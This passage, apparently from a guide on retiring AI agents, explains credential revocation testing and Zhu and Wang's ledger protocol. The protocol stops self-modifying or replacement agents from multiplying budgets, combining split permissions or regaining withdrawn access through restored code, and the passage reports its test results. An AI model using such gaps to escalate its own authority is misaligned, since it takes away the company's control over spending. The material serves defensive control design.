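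Frimpong admits that companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, since they would be collecting evidence against themselves. He expects it to work mainly where regulators or large customers demand it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly.

The invoice agent may have marked certain suppliers as reliable in the company's accounts. Those labels remain after the agent is gone, so somebody should decide whether to trust them. If no new agent takes over, the company also has to check that its staff can still match bills to orders themselves.

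### Checking that the support agent still works

The company should test the support agent before the retirement starts and again after each step that removes access, so that it can compare the results. In each test, the agent could look up an invented customer, find a contract through the search agent, draft a reply and issue a small refund in a test account. If the contract search fails after step 4, for example, the company probably cancelled a shared credential or grant in that step.

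A test that succeeds immediately may still mislead, because a token obtained with a shared key can outlast the key. The company should repeat the test after all the old tokens expire, and monitor the next month-end, when less common tasks run.

A test task in *AuthorityLens* (2026) sets a useful standard for replacing credentials. The old logins and sessions must stop working, while requests from the remaining programs continue without interruption or duplicates. Those programs must also keep the same permissions. This last condition matters because an administrator who finds the support agent broken may be tempted to give it the retired agent's permissions. The support agent should still be unable to enter payments.

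### One budget, two successors

When a new agent takes over the invoice agent's work, the company also has to decide how much of the old agent's authority to pass on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study this problem for agents that change their own code. Such an agent can produce several new versions of itself, and each may look acceptable when checked on its own.

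In one example, an agent may spend 100 units and run one copy at a time. It produces two successors, both with harmless changes. A rule that checks each successor separately gives each one the original permission, so together they can spend 200 units and run two copies. If each successor produces two more on the same terms, the total spending limit is 400 units, and after *n* rounds it is 100 × 2ⁿ.

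The same mistake can happen without self-modifying agents. Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with two agents, one for domestic suppliers and one for foreign suppliers, and gives each the old monthly limit of $100,000. Together they can now spend $200,000 a month, which nobody has approved.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to divide the authority instead of copying it. A ledger outside the agents records the original grant and everything spent under it, and enforces this rule:

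c + Σ b(g) ≤ B

Here *B* is the original grant, *c* is what all versions have spent so far, and *b(g)* is what an active version *g* may still spend. If the old agent has spent 25 of its 100 units, its two successors might get 40 and 35:

25 + 40 + 35 = 100

Copying the old agent's remaining 75 units to both would give 25 + 75 + 75 = 175, so the ledger would refuse.

Permissions that don't involve money need similar care. An agent might be allowed to send payroll data to the bank and price lists to suppliers. If a system stores this as separate permissions to read payroll data and to write to suppliers, and gives one to each successor, the two successors could cooperate to send payroll data to suppliers. Zhu and Wang therefore keep each permitted combination of data, action and destination together.

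### Switching versions in one step

If a company replaces an agent in two steps, its system can crash between them. If it has activated the new invoice agent but not yet disabled the old one, both can pay the same bill. If it has disabled the old one but not yet activated the new one, neither can pay suppliers. Zhu and Wang's ledger makes both changes in a single operation, so after a crash exactly one version has the authority.

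The old version may keep running after the switch, but it can't make new payments as long as every request passes through a program that checks the ledger and rejects those from the old version. The new version can run tests before the switch without any authority.

The design makes a gradual changeover harder. An old version can't stay active with a smaller limit while its successor tries out the work. The company would have to replace the old version with two successors, one running the old code. In the prototype, two active versions also can't have the same type of permission, so they couldn't both enter the same kind of payment.

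An ordinary replacement also pauses new payments briefly, because the ledger first reserves the old version's remaining authority for the new one, and the old version can't make new payments while the reservation lasts. The prototype has no timer to release a reservation, so a replacement that stalls at this point could stop payments until somebody intervenes.

How a company removes an old version determines whether its successors keep their access. In an ordinary replacement, the old version loses its authority and the successor keeps what it received. If the company discovers the old version was compromised, it can revoke that version's whole line, and every version descended from it loses access, including any that were offline at the time. To keep using one of them, the company has to issue a new grant that doesn't depend on the old line.

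### Old code, new approval

Suppose the new invoice agent makes mistakes and the company restores the old one. The old agent's code is identical to what the company approved two years ago, so its fingerprint is the same. A system that tied approval to the fingerprint would give the agent all its old access again, including any permissions withdrawn since then.

In Zhu and Wang's design, restored code counts as a new version. It gets a new serial number, needs new evidence and a new approval, and can't use the old version's records. Its budget is limited to what earlier versions haven't spent. If they have spent 90 units of a 100-unit budget, the restored version can have at most ten, because restoring the old code doesn't undo the spending.

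Restoring an agent from a saved state can also make it repeat its actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that a restored agent may word a request slightly differently the second time, so a payment service doesn't recognise it as a duplicate and pays again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll an agent back, so there is little research on doing it safely.

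During an outage, a company may not be able to wait for a fresh approval of an agent's old version. It can prepare by testing that version regularly, so that the approver has recent results and only has to decide whether to use it.

### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases, 14 that a system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They compared their protocol with four simpler rules:

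| Rule | Right decisions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access while the session lasts | 14 of 32 | Allowed everything it should have refused |
| Refuse any version that differs from the approved one | 18 of 32 | Refused every legitimate successor |
| Revoke access along chains of delegation | 23 of 32 | Missed weakened controls, copied authority, overlapping versions and restored code |
| Check each new version separately against the old limits | 29 of 32 | Missed copied authority and two cases of inherited authority |
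| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 of 32 | None |

Checking each version separately looks almost as good as the full protocol, but 24 of the cases concern a change to a single agent. Only six cases test violations that involve handing authority from one version to another, and checking each version separately missed three of them. Zhu and Wang designed the cases and wrote simplified versions of the competing rules, so the scores don't show how existing products would perform.

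Zhu and Wang then interrupted a replacement at 16 points while the ledger was saving it. After each restart, exactly one version was active, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four. In 32 further tests, two successors competed for the same authority in different orders, and exactly one succeeded each time. The 32 main cases each ran through two kinds of connection, and a separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 runs. It rejected 28 records that they had altered.

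Two tests used public software for self-changing agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, a changed copy started in a new process and took over the original's authority, and the ledger rejected the original's next request. Zhu and Wang prepared the change to the Darwin Gödel Machine themselves and didn't run its full self-improvement process. Nobody has yet tested the protocol on agents that keep rewriting themselves without supervision.

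Its guarantees come from a proof with ten assumptions. The most demanding ones for a company are these:

- Every important action passes through the program that checks the ledger.
- The ledger contains every version and its parent, and nobody can rewrite it.
- The description of each action includes everything relevant, such as the amount and the recipient.
- The people or programs that approve a new version are who they claim to be, and the version's proposer doesn't control them.

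The prototype accepts callers' stated identities without checking a signature. Its crash tests used a single stored file, so they don't cover a ledger spread over several machines. It can't merge two versions into one. Its list of a version's components includes the code, the model and the memory rules but has no separate entry for the prompt, so a company would have to add one.

A company with one invoice agent can get much of the benefit with a simpler setup. Its payment service could store one field naming the agent allowed to enter payments and one running total for the month. Changing the name transfers the authority in one step, because the field can hold only one name. The total is kept for the job rather than for each agent, so a new or restored agent can't start again from zero. This works only if the new agent has its own key.
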